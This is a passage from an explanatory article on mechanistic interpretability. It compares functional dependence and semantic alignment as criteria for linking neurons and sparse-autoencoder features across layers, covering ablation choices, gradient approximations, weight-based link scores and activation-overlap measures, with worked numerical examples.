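# Functional dependence and semantic alignment as criteria for linking neurons across layers

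## What it means to link two units in adjacent layers

Circuit analysis is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what algorithm a trained neural network has learned by examining its weights and activations. It represents the network's computation as a graph whose nodes are parts of the network, such as single neurons, and whose arrows run from earlier parts to the later parts they feed. Researchers have used two rules to decide when to connect two nodes with an arrow. Under functional dependence, they draw an arrow if switching off the earlier node changes the activity of the later one. Under semantic alignment, they draw an arrow if both nodes appear to represent the same thing, for instance because the same photographs excite both.

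### Units and layers

A neural network processes its input layer by layer. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, called activations, and produces another list for the next layer. In the simplest case the step from layer $l$ to layer $l+1$ is

$$a^{l+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W a^{l} + b),$$

where $W$ is a matrix of learned weights and $b$ a list of learned offsets. ReLU is the nonlinearity: it leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A positive weight from one number to another means that activity in the first raises the second, and a negative weight means that it lowers it. Because of the ReLU, a number in the later layer can receive a good deal of input and still sit at zero.

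A *unit* is any node that an analyst may link to another, and what counts as one depends on the network. In convolutional networks, which process images, a channel applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. Its activation is a map of where its pattern appears, and the connection between two channels is also a small grid of weights. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, alternate attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, with layers of ordinary neurons. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) studies image classifiers of both types. It takes a channel as the unit in a convolutional network and a hidden dimension (one entry in a layer's list of activations) as the unit in a transformer.

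Many of these units are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. It also points out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, their one connection stands for 25 connections between meanings, which nobody can consider separately.

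The *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an attempt to get units with fewer meanings. It is a separate model that researchers train to rewrite one layer's activations as a sparse sum of many features. In the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026),

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f(x) + b_{\text{dec}},$$

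where $x$ is the layer's list of $n$ activations, $f(x)$ is a much longer list of $m$ feature activations, $\sigma$ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many features active at once. Each feature then has an *encoder direction*, the row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ that it reads from, and a *decoder direction*, the column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ that it writes to. Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer, so no weight in the network joins a feature in one layer to a feature in the next. An influence between them has to pass through the first feature's decoder direction, whatever the network does in between, and the second feature's encoder direction.

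Many networks also have *skip connections*, paths that add a layer's input to its output:

$$x^{l+1} = x^{l} + F(x^{l}).$$

In a transformer, the running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that each layer reads from through a linear map and writes to by addition. What a layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it. ResNets, a family of image classifiers, also have skip connections, but with nonlinearities on the path or where layers access it. InceptionV1 has no skip connections.

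A *carried-over unit* is a downstream unit that mostly repeats an upstream unit because a skip connection passes the signal on. For SAE features on a residual stream, if the upstream feature has activation $f_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, and the downstream feature has encoder direction $e_j$, then the downstream feature receives $f_i\,(e_j \cdot d_i)$ through the skip connection, even where $F$ contributes nothing. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, followed a feature for panic and fear through six successive layers of the language model GPT-2 small and found that its correlation with its successor was 0.96 or higher at each step.

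### Circuits and links

A *circuit* is a set of units and links proposed as the part of a network that carries out some computation. A *link* is a directed connection from an upstream unit, in the earlier layer, to a downstream unit, in the later one. Since computation runs in one direction, the units and links form a graph with no loops. Authors differ on what kind of computation to look for. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) follows the common practice of selecting a subgraph for a target behaviour of the whole model. In *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (2024), Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues look for the subgraph that builds an intermediate representation, such as the concept of a car, which may affect many outputs.

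A link must follow the direction of computation, which excludes many measurable relations between units. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) describes a method that suppresses a neuron by altering the network's input until the neuron goes quiet, then records what happened to the other neurons. Altering the input affects neurons throughout the network, including those that come before the suppressed one. In a set of ten-edge graphs for one small handcrafted network, only four edges ran forward between directly connected neurons and could therefore appear in a circuit. Of the other six, two joined neurons in the same layer and four pointed backwards.

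Linking only adjacent layers is partly a convenience. In a network without skip connections, a unit can send its signal directly only to the next layer. In a transformer, however, a layer can read what a much earlier layer wrote to the residual stream, so Elhage and colleagues define "virtual weights" between any two layers as the product of the earlier layer's writing weights and the later layer's reading weights. A graph of adjacent layers can show such a connection only as a chain of carried-over units, and may not show it at all.

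Choosing the links is a separate problem from choosing the units. *Query Circuits* (2025) notes that a circuit's edges suffice to specify it, since every edge names the two nodes at its ends. A list of nodes is not enough, because ten units in one layer and ten in the next have a hundred possible links, any of which may or may not exist. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) set aside which neurons to study and discuss only which connections to look at. They usually choose those with the largest weights, but concede that this leaves a long tail of small weights and that they do not know how much of the explanation lies there. Even in GPT-2 small, Balcells and colleagues count about 300,000 SAE features across the layers and about 6 billion possible edges between features in adjacent layers.

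### Two questions about one link

Functional dependence is how much the downstream unit's activation changes when an experimenter *ablates* the upstream unit, which means replacing its activation with zero, an average or a value from another input. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) used ablation on a model trained on biological data, zeroing each of 4,065 SAE features at one layer in turn, running the model onward from there, and recording which SAE features in three later layers changed.

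Semantic alignment is the degree to which the two units appear to represent the same thing. Researchers can assess it without intervening on the network, using the inputs that activate both units, the labels that people or language models have given each unit, or the directions each unit reads from and writes to.

One unit can depend on another whether or not the two represent the same thing. Olah and colleagues found a car detector in a middle layer of InceptionV1 that uses features from earlier layers to respond to wheels in the lower part of its field of view and windows in the upper part. Suppose an analyst ablates an upstream wheel detector, and the car detector's activation on a set of street photographs drops by half. The car detector depends on the wheel detector, at least for those photographs, but this doesn't show whether they represent the same thing. The drop could be the same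 size whether the wheel detector fires just as strongly for bicycles and prams or only for car wheels, in which case nearly the same photographs would excite both units.

Suppose the analyst starts from the photographs instead and finds that both units fire strongly on parked cars. The car detector may take input from the wheel detector, or it may work entirely from windows and bodywork. Both units would fire on the same pictures in either case, because cars have wheels. Only an intervention or a look at the weights could distinguish the two cases.

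### From hand-drawn circuits to scores

Both questions were already present in the 2020 work on InceptionV1, though nobody had to separate them. Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, worked largely by hand. They looked at the weights between neurons in neighbouring layers for evidence of dependence, and at a feature visualisation of each neuron for evidence of its meaning. A feature visualisation is an image that an optimiser has adjusted to make the neuron fire as strongly as possible. Voss and colleagues compare these images to the variable names that a programmer makes up while reverse-engineering compiled code.

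Their clearest case is a family of curve detectors. The weights from an early curve detector to a fuller curve detector of the same orientation form a five-by-five grid, and the positive weights lie along the shape of the curve. Early detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights to the fuller detector. The arc of positive weights would look odd to someone who knew only the numbers, but with the pictures alongside, it makes sense as a search for short tangent pieces at each point along the curve. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) later used this understanding to set the weights of an artificial network by hand, and its curve detectors approximated the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations. That is good evidence that they had understood the curve circuit correctly, but we can infer little from it about units with messier weights.

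*Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) credits the approach with giving strong visual intuition for how simple features combine into complex ones, but this requires a person to look at each pair. Weight size is the easiest part of the procedure to automate, but it also turned out to be a poor guide when used alone. Rajaram and colleagues retrained InceptionV1 on composite images, each showing objects from two categories, and then cut out sets of neurons that were supposed to carry one of the categories. Cutting neurons chosen for their large weights or at random had a negligible effect on classification, while cutting neurons chosen by the team's own score, which combines activations with gradients, had a large effect. The comparison is a little unfair to the 2020 method, which also had a person inspecting the pictures, and it tests sets of neurons rather than single links,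 but a large weight still matters only if the neuron it comes from is active on the inputs in question.

Automated methods had to replace the analyst's judgement with numbers, but they replaced different parts of it. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the importance of every edge in a language model's graph from two forward passes and one backward pass, then prune the least important edges. They define importance as an edge's effect on the model's task performance, which differs from its effect on the downstream unit. Balcells and colleagues instead computed the statistical similarity between features in adjacent layers, then used ablation as a check. Kwon and colleagues separately score what they call functional dependency and semantic alignment, and require a link to pass both. By 2026, automation had advanced enough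 for the software library *CircuitKIT* (2026) to combine thirteen circuit-discovery algorithms in one workflow.

### The four combinations

Functional dependence and semantic alignment both come in degrees, so any method that uses them needs cut-offs, and a pair of units close to a cut-off can fall on either side of it. Once the cut-offs are fixed, a pair can show both, dependence alone, alignment alone, or neither. The examples from InceptionV1 infer dependence from the weights, and the number-plate example is imaginary.

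| | High alignment | Low alignment |
|---|---|---|
| **High dependence** | An early curve detector and the fuller curve detector of the same orientation; a feature and its carried-over copy | A car detector and the dog detectors in the next layer that also receive the car signal |
| **Low dependence** | A number-plate detector and a car detector that works only from wheels and windows | A curve detector and a later unit for something unrelated, with a weight near zero between them |

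High dependence with high alignment is harder to interpret than it looks because it covers two different situations. The fuller curve detector combines many early detectors into a more selective one. The carried-over panic feature in GPT-2 small repeats an earlier feature, so a link to it may not reflect any computation.

Researchers disagree most about pairs of units with high dependence and low alignment. Kwon and colleagues regard strong dependence between semantically unrelated units as a likely source of spurious connections, which are hard to interpret and may misrepresent how the units relate. Yet the dog detectors in the table come from one of the main findings of the 2020 work. InceptionV1 builds a clean car detector in one layer, but in the next it spreads the car signal across a number of neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and explain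 it as a way of saving neurons, since cars and dogs rarely appear together. The images that activate those neurons most strongly would presumably show dogs, so a rule that required shared images would discard the links even though they carry the car information. The same risk applies, to a lesser degree, to a wheel detector that also fires for bicycles and prams.

The combination of low dependence and high alignment has received less attention. Kwon and colleagues give example pairs for the other three combinations of their two scores but none for this one. Balcells and colleagues note that two correlated features could in principle fire "via completely unrelated mechanisms", though they think it more plausible that the upstream feature causes the downstream one to fire. A method that links units by similarity alone cannot distinguish these two cases.

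## Measuring dependence by intervention, gradients and weights

The direct way to measure functional dependence is to intervene on the network. An experimenter runs an input $x$ through it and stores the activations of the upstream unit, $a_i$, and the downstream unit, $a_j$. The experimenter then runs the same input again, overwrites the upstream activation with some other value $v$, and lets the later layers recompute from there. The ablation score is the difference between the two runs:

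$$D_{ij}(x, v) = a_j(x) - a_j(x \mid a_i \leftarrow v).$$

Suppose the upstream unit has the value 6 on some input and averages 4 over the dataset, and the downstream unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5\,a_i - 1)$, which gives 2 on this input. Setting the upstream unit to zero makes the ReLU's input −1, so the downstream unit falls to 0 and the score is 2. Setting it to its mean lowers the downstream unit to 1, for a score of 1. Replacing it with its value on another input, where it is 10, raises the downstream unit to 4, for a score of −2.

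All three scores are exact for the same weight and input. They differ because an ablation compares the upstream unit's actual value with a replacement value, and each score uses a different replacement. An ablation score therefore means little unless we know the replacement value.

### Choosing the replacement value

Zero is the simplest replacement value, but Li and Subramani (2026) point out in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that it is arbitrary and not necessarily neutral for the network. If a neuron's activation is usually near 4, the later layers may never have received a zero from it during training. Some of the resulting change could then come from the unusual input rather than from the loss of information. This objection is weaker for SAE features, which are off on most inputs, so zero is their most common value.

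Mean ablation keeps the unit's typical contribution and removes only what distinguishes the current input. The experimenter must choose which mean to use. Li and Subramani average over altered versions of the prompts for one task, separately at each position in the text, which can give quite different values from an average over general text. The mean may also be a value the unit never takes, such as a mean of 4 for a unit that is always either 0 or 8.

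Counterfactual replacement swaps a unit's value for the value it takes on a closely matched input. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, build pairs such as "The keys on the table", which calls for "are", and "The key on the table", which calls for "is". They run the model on one sentence and insert activations from the other. The network really produces each inserted value, and the comparison isolates grammatical number because the sentences share nearly everything else. But the test cannot detect dependence on what the sentences share. If a unit responds to furniture, it will have much the same value in both sentences, so swapping them will change almost nothing, however heavily the downstream unit relies on it.

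Resampling is a looser version that takes the replacement from a randomly drawn input. The score then depends on the draw, as the value of 10 in the example shows, so an experimenter has to average over many draws.

### Averaging, scaling and the choice of target

A score for one input describes only that input. If the upstream unit in the example had the value 1, the downstream unit would be at 0 with or without it, and zero ablation would give a score of 0 even though the weight is still 0.5. Averaging over a dataset addresses this, but for units that rarely fire, most terms in the average are zero. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, average only over the positions in a text where the upstream features are active. This gives a larger and more informative number, but it doesn't measure dependence in the rest of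 the text.

Signed scores can also cancel when averaged. A drop of 2 on one input and a rise of 2 on another average to zero. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) warn in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* that such cancellation can make an incomplete explanation look complete, but they also describe a case where it is useful. A researcher who wants to find where a model stores facts about animals might use prompts that ask which of two animals is bigger. Parts of the model that merely favour common words will also show an effect. If half of the prompts ask which animal is smaller instead, the preference for common words helps as often as it hurts, so its effect averages out. Taking absolute values before averaging would prevent this cancellation.

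Measured dependence can vary with the choice of inputs, even when they all seem to pose the same task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) discusses evidence that gradient-based methods can find substantially different circuits when an input is rephrased. A score averaged over one sentence template may therefore depend on the template as much as on the task.

A raw change of 2 may be huge for one downstream unit and trivial for another, so the change can be divided by the downstream unit's original activation. In the example, this gives drops of 100 per cent under zero ablation and 50 per cent under mean ablation. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instead replace the activations along every route that is unimportant under their hypothesis, and divide the resulting change by the change from replacing the whole input. One minus this ratio is the proportion explained. It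 can fall below zero. It can also be misleadingly high, because if replacing the whole input makes the model confidently wrong, the denominator is so large that even a poor explanation scores close to 100 per cent.

Droste and colleagues divide each effect by the standard deviation of the downstream feature, because SAE features vary widely in scale and those with large activations would otherwise dominate the results. They count an effect as strong if it reaches two standard deviations, but a sparse feature may reach that threshold after only a small change. If a feature fires at a constant strength on one token in a thousand, its standard deviation over all tokens is about 3 per cent of that strength. Switching it off completely is then an effect of about 32 standard deviations, and losing about 6 per cent of its activation is enough to pass the threshold. In one experiment on the small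 language model Pythia-160M, they ablated features in the residual stream and measured features in the output of the next layer of neurons. Of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs, 91.9 per cent reached the threshold, and the median effect was 40.6 standard deviations. The effects are real, but sparsity probably accounts for much of their apparent size.

Finally, the experimenter has to choose what to measure. Since a link is a claim about two units, the natural choice is the downstream unit, which Kwon and colleagues' Neuron Sensitivity Score uses. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) also use it in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*. They remove an upstream SAE feature and record whether the downstream feature switches off and how much its activation changes. In the ReLU example, the link would pass the switch-off test under zero ablation but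 fail it under mean ablation.

Much of the work on language models measures the final output, usually the probability of the right answer, rather than the downstream unit. This shows whether a unit matters for a task, but it is weak evidence about any particular link. Intervening on an upstream unit can change the answer through other units while leaving the proposed downstream unit unchanged. It can also silence the downstream unit without affecting the answer, if the rest of the network can produce the answer without that unit.

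### Direct and total effects

Skip connections, attention layers and intervening layers let one unit affect another through routes other than a weight that joins them directly. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) illustrates this with three nodes, where A feeds B both directly and through C. Changing A and measuring the change in B gives the *total effect*, which includes the route through C. To measure the *direct effect*, the experimenter changes the value that A passes to B but not the value it passes to C.

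To show the difference, we can extend the ReLU example with a relay unit $c$ that copies the upstream unit's value, so that the downstream unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5\,a_i + 0.25\,c - 2.5)$. With both values at 6, the result is again 2. Replacing the upstream value with its mean of 4 lowers the result by 1.5 in total. Changing only the direct route lowers it by 1, and changing only the relay lowers it by 0.5, so the two separate drops sum to the total drop.

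With zero ablation, the separate effects do not add up to the joint effect. Removing both contributions lowers the downstream unit by 2, which is as far as it can fall. Removing only the direct contribution also lowers it by 2, and removing only the relay's contribution lowers it by 1.5. Neither contribution alone is enough to keep the unit at its full value, so each appears responsible for most of the effect.

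The answer also depends on the direction of the experiment. Suppose that the experimenter starts from the run in which both contributions are zero, and restores them one at a time. Restoring the relay's contribution raises the downstream unit by nothing at all, because 1.5 is not enough to overcome the offset of −2.5. Restoring the direct contribution raises it by 0.5. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) expresses the general relation as

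$$\text{TE} = \text{PIE} + \text{PDE} + \text{INT},$$

where TE is the total effect, PIE is the effect of restoring only the indirect route, PDE is the effect of restoring only the direct one, and INT is the interaction between them. In the example these are 2, 0, 0.5 and 1.5. Removing the relay from an intact run measures PIE plus INT, while restoring it to an ablated run measures PIE alone. Two careful experimenters could therefore report 1.5 and 0 for the same route, and both would be right.

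*Path patching* isolates chosen routes in a real network. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) used it to study how GPT-2 small predicts which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. The experimenter first runs the original sentence and an altered one, storing the activations of both. The experimenter then reruns the original sentence with one attention head, the sender, set to its value from the altered sentence. Every other head stays frozen at its original value, while the layers of ordinary neurons recompute. The experimenter saves the value that the receiving unit would have taken, then runs the original sentence once more with the receiver set to that value to measure how the output changes. To measure only the link between sender and receiver, one could stop at the saved value and compare it with the original one.

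Which effects count as "direct" here depends on what the experimenter freezes. The procedure blocks routes through other attention heads but allows routes through the neurons, so an effect that runs from one head through a layer of neurons to another head still counts as direct. Even so, path patching separates cases that ordinary ablation cannot. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of a chain in which A affects C only through B, and a second structure in which A also affects C directly. Ablating whole components gives the same result for both.

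Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised the technique to any set of paths. They write the network out as one long equation and give each route from input to output its own copy of the input. A network of two layers with skip connections,

$$y = f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x,$$

contains four copies of $x$ and so has four routes. The experimenter can feed the altered input into some copies and the original into the rest. Each further layer doubles the number of routes, which limits how finely anyone can apply this to a deep network.

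They tried it on induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever followed it. To do this, a head has to read the word it will copy. They proposed that the induction heads in a two-layer model read this word directly from the skip connection, and tested this by replacing the input along all the other routes into that part of the heads' computation. The proposal explained 64.1 per cent of the heads' effect on the model's loss. When they also kept the routes from the same word through the first layer's attention heads, the figure rose to 86.2 per cent. Much of the induction heads' information therefore came through the first layer's heads, which a graph with only the direct link would have left out.

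### Gradient estimates

Ablation needs a separate run for every upstream unit on every input, which is too slow for the hundreds of thousands of SAE features in even a small language model. Gradients offer an approximation. The gradient $\partial a_j / \partial a_i$ is the rate at which the downstream unit changes as the upstream unit changes slightly. *Attribution patching* multiplies this rate by the size of the proposed replacement:

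$$\hat{D}_{ij} = (a_i(x) - v)\,\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial a_i}.$$

One backward pass from a target gives this estimate for every upstream unit at once. Syed and colleagues' version takes so little compute because its target is the model's answer, so a single backward pass covers the whole network. When the targets are downstream units, each needs its own backward pass.

The estimate uses the slope at the current input for the whole change to the replacement value. In the first version of the ReLU example, the slope is 0.5, so the estimate for zero ablation is 6 × 0.5 = 3. This is too large, because the ReLU is flat once the upstream unit drops below 2, so the downstream unit can only fall by 2. For replacement by the mean, the estimate is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is exact because the slope stays at 0.5 between 6 and 4.

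Rajaram and colleagues' score between layers multiplies the upstream unit's activation by the gradient of the downstream unit, which amounts to attribution patching with a replacement value of zero. It gives 3 in the example and overstates the dependence for the same reason. The score can also understate dependence, which is a more serious error for circuit discovery. Suppose the downstream unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 0.5\,a_i)$, so that the upstream unit, at 6, is holding it at zero. Ablating the upstream unit to zero would raise the downstream unit to 1, but the gradient is zero, so the score is too. The method therefore misses an inhibitory link when the inhibition is active.

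Integrated gradients deal with both problems by averaging the slope along the whole line between the replacement value and the actual one. In the original example, the slope from 0 to 6 is 0 for the first third and 0.5 for the rest, so it averages one third. Multiplying by 6 gives 2, the true zero-ablation score. With a single upstream unit and everything else fixed, the result is always exact if the average is fine enough. In practice the average is rather coarse. Li and Subramani use five steps, following an earlier recommendation. Five evenly spaced points starting from zero would give 1.8 in the example.

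EAP-IG gradually moves the whole input from the altered prompt to the original one and collects gradients for each component along the way. Because all the other components change at the same time, the average gradient for one component reflects network states that would never occur if an experimenter ablated that component alone.

Relevance patching (RelP), another repair, keeps the same product but changes the backward pass. It holds attention patterns and normalisation factors constant and replaces the slope of each nonlinearity with the ratio of its output to its input. For a ReLU this ratio equals the slope, so the estimate in the example would still be 3. Using the ratio makes a difference only for smoother nonlinearities, such as those in most recent language models.

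Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG and RelP on five language models and six tasks, measuring effects on the model's answer. The two methods' scores had a mean rank correlation of only 0.36. Their circuits for the same task shared 23 per cent of their combined components, whereas EAP-IG circuits for two *different* tasks shared 56 per cent. Some of the disagreement may come from where each method takes its gradients, since RelP uses only the altered prompt. But both are meant to approximate the effect of replacing a component, and a researcher who used only one would not see the disagreement.

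In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) use gradients to score links between SAE features. They multiply three quantities: the change in the upstream feature between two matched inputs, the gradient of the downstream feature with respect to the upstream one, and the gradient of the model's output with respect to the downstream feature. Because of the last factor, the score is zero if the output is insensitive to the downstream feature on these inputs, however strongly the two features are connected. That is reasonable for explaining the output, but it means a missing link is not evidence that two features are independent. The score also relies on two local gradients, each of which may not predict the effect of a larger change.

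### Links from decoder and encoder directions

The virtual weights that Elhage and colleagues define between layers have a counterpart for single features. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, compute it with transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but instead of rewriting a layer's activations it learns to predict a layer's output from its input, through a sparse set of features. It can therefore stand in for a layer of ordinary neurons. In the form that Laptev and colleagues give, the contribution of upstream feature $i$ to downstream feature $j$ is

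$$a_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j),$$

which has the same form as the signal that reaches a carried-over unit through a skip connection, with $d_i$ the decoder direction and $e_j$ the encoder direction.

If the product $d_i \cdot e_j$ is 0.5 in the ReLU example, the contribution is 6 × 0.5 = 3, the same as gradient times activation. This is exactly how much the *input* to the downstream ReLU would fall, from 2 to −1, if the upstream unit went to zero. The downstream activation would fall by only 2, because it stops at zero.

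The product $d_i \cdot e_j$ does not depend on the input, so a researcher can compute it for every pair of features without running the model and use it to list candidate links. However, the product can be large for two features that never fire on the same text, in which case the link has no practical role. Multiplying by $a_i$ removes links from inactive upstream features, but the downstream feature may still be far below its threshold for reasons unrelated to the link.

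The formula also covers only the direct path through the residual stream. It ignores changes in normalisation and anything that attention heads or intermediate layers do to the signal. This omission is worse for ordinary SAE features on the residual stream, because the formula does not capture what the layer of neurons between two SAEs computes. One feature may still depend strongly on another through those neurons even when their product is near zero.

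Attribution graphs extend the idea to a complete computation on one prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) replace all of a language model's layers of neurons with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and can write to the outputs of several later ones. They run a prompt through the original model and hold the substitute's attention patterns and normalisation factors constant at their values from that run. They also add error terms for what the transcoder fails to reproduce, so that the substitute gives the same output as the original on this prompt.

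With those quantities fixed, everything between two features is linear. The score of a link is

$$A_{i \to j} = a_i\,(d_i^{\top} J\, e_j),$$

where $J$ is the linear map that carries a signal from the place where feature $i$ writes to the place where feature $j$ reads. It includes the skip connections and the fixed attention patterns but excludes routes through other features. If a feature writes to several layers, the score is the sum over all of them. One backward pass from feature $j$ gives all its incoming links, and these add up exactly, together with the feature's offset, to its input before the nonlinearity.

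This is a direct effect in the strict sense, and the exact sum makes it easy to read. However, much of what an attention head does is choose which word to attend to, and the link score leaves out any effect the upstream feature has on that choice because the attention pattern is held constant. The graph also includes the error terms as unexplained sources. The most important limitation is that the links describe the substitute model, and the original could arrive at the same output by a different route. The Anthropic team therefore perturbed features in the original model to check whether the effects matched the graph.

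### Whether conclusions survive a change of ablation type

In 2026, researchers tested this mostly on groups of components and whole tasks, rather than on links between single units. Their results suggest that broad comparisons hold up but effect sizes do not.

Li and Subramani repeated their main experiments with mean ablation in place of zero ablation, and their overall findings held. At their main setting, the accuracy losses from ablating attention heads and whole layers of neurons correlated at 0.97 between the two procedures. For circuits made of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.80 or 0.86, depending on the attribution method.

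Han and colleagues reached a similar result with three kinds of replacement. They had identified the neurons most important for each of 46 tasks, in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Ablating the neurons for one task did more damage to other tasks in the same area than to tasks in different areas, and this remained true for every replacement in the model they checked, Qwen2.5-32B. The average drops in accuracy on tasks in the same area were nevertheless very different:

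| Area | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The counterfactual drops are two to eight times as large as the others. Han and colleagues explain that a counterfactual value pushes the model towards the wrong answer, whereas a mean or a zero only removes information. Zero ablation does more damage than mean ablation in two areas and less in the other two, so no single conversion factor would put the three on a common scale. This complicates link discovery, because a method that keeps every link above a fixed cut-off will produce a different graph under each replacement, even if the ranking of links stays much the same.

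The ranking can also change with the replacement value. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup heads, which are attention heads that take over when others fail, in GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone separated backups from other heads with a score of 0.603 under zero ablation and 0.753 under mean ablation, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A ranking that accounted for what happens when other heads are already missing scored between 0.941 and 0.974 under four kinds of replacement. At least in this case, the measurement that was sensitive to the replacement value was also poorly suited to redundant parts.

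The results of larger ablations seem to depend more on the choice of replacement values. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports circuits found by replacing everything outside the circuit with values from an altered prompt. When researchers used means as the replacement values instead, the circuits for completing Python documentation scored 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, but one in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The paper links this sensitivity to the number of edges that the test removes. Ablating a single upstream unit disturbs far less of the network, so link scores may vary less, although this experiment doesn't test that.

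Zero ablation can itself produce odd results. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a set of heads that the discovery method had scored near zero performed surprisingly well in Llama-3B when the experimenters zeroed all the other heads. Yet removing the same set did much less damage than removing the proposed circuit. The paper suggests that zeroing the other heads may have removed interference. If so, good performance after zero ablation need not mean that the surviving heads normally perform the task.

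Small effects are especially hard to trust because they can depend on the type of ablation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* studies how five Pythia models copy a word from earlier in the prompt, using separate circuits for common and rare words. Adding the edges unique to one circuit to the core shared by all the circuits improved accuracy slightly more on that circuit's words than on other words. With randomly drawn replacement values, this advantage was between 0.016 and 0.029 in accuracy and statistically significant in all five models. It was at most 0.012 under zero ablation, and it was not significant in any model under mean ablation. The paper concludes that the advantage is probably a by-product of the random replacements.

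The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it first appears. Zero ablation reduced the larger models almost to guessing, which left little room for any advantage to show. Under mean ablation, the estimated advantage in the three largest models was larger than before, between about 0.05 and 0.07, but too uncertain to be significant. The shared core alone also nearly stopped working under mean ablation. The three procedures give conflicting results on whether the effect exists, and two of them damaged the larger models too much to settle the question.

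## Measuring whether two units represent the same thing

Experimenters can observe one unit's effect on another, but they can't directly observe what a unit represents. Semantic alignment scores therefore rely on indirect evidence from activating inputs, labels or directions. Kwon and colleagues reduce alignment to one number, the Semantic Flow Score, but the available measures can give very different results for the same pair of units.

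### Shared activating inputs

The simplest comparison uses the $k$ inputs that activate each unit most strongly. If $T_i$ is this set for the upstream unit and $T_j$ is the set for the downstream unit, their *activation overlap* is

$$O_{ij} = \frac{|T_i \cap T_j|}{k}.$$

In a dataset of $N$ inputs, the top-$k$ sets of two unrelated units share $k^2/N$ inputs on average. Two random top-50 sets from 50,000 images share 0.05 images on average, and the chance that they share any is about 5 per cent. But two layers with 512 channels each have 262,144 possible pairs. If all of them were unrelated, about 12,800 pairs would share at least one image, about 300 would share at least two, and about five would share at least three. One or two shared images are therefore weak evidence for a link found by searching all pairs. Even a larger overlap may not mean that two units represent the same thing, since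 some unusual images, such as ones with very high contrast, may excite many units at once.

A low overlap is also hard to interpret. Two dog detectors could both respond to all 5,000 dog photographs in the dataset but rank them in unrelated orders. Their top-50 sets would then share only 0.5 images on average, even though the two units respond to the same things.

Counting every input on which a unit is active avoids this problem, but it requires a threshold for "active". Balcells and colleagues set theirs at 20 per cent of each feature's highest activation, because the maximum varies so much between SAE features that no fixed value would suit them all. If $A_i$ and $A_j$ are the sets of inputs on which the two units are active, then

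$$\text{Jaccard} = \frac{|A_i \cap A_j|}{|A_i \cup A_j|}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{|A_i \cap A_j|}{|A_i|}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{|A_i \cap A_j|}{|A_j|}.$$

Sufficiency is how often the downstream unit fires when the upstream unit does, and necessity is how often the upstream unit fires when the downstream unit does. Suppose an upstream wheel detector fires on 100 images, and a downstream car detector fires on 40 of those images and no others. Necessity is 1, while sufficiency and Jaccard similarity are both 0.4. High necessity alone therefore doesn't show that two units represent the same thing, because the upstream unit may respond to a much broader class of images.

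Sufficiency and necessity measure implication rather than sameness, and Balcells and colleagues use them that way. In GPT-2 small, they found a feature for Estonia with two upstream features, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names, particularly Estonian ones. Both necessity scores were at least 0.999, so the Estonia feature almost never fires without both upstream features. Balcells and colleagues describe the result as resembling an AND gate, but an AND gate also fires whenever both inputs do, and necessity does not measure that.

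These scores also have different chance levels. For unrelated units, the expected sufficiency is the downstream unit's firing rate, so a downstream unit that is active on 90 per cent of inputs will score about 0.9 with any unrelated upstream unit. Necessity is similarly inflated when the upstream unit fires on nearly all inputs.

Pearson correlation uses the strength of each activation and needs no threshold:

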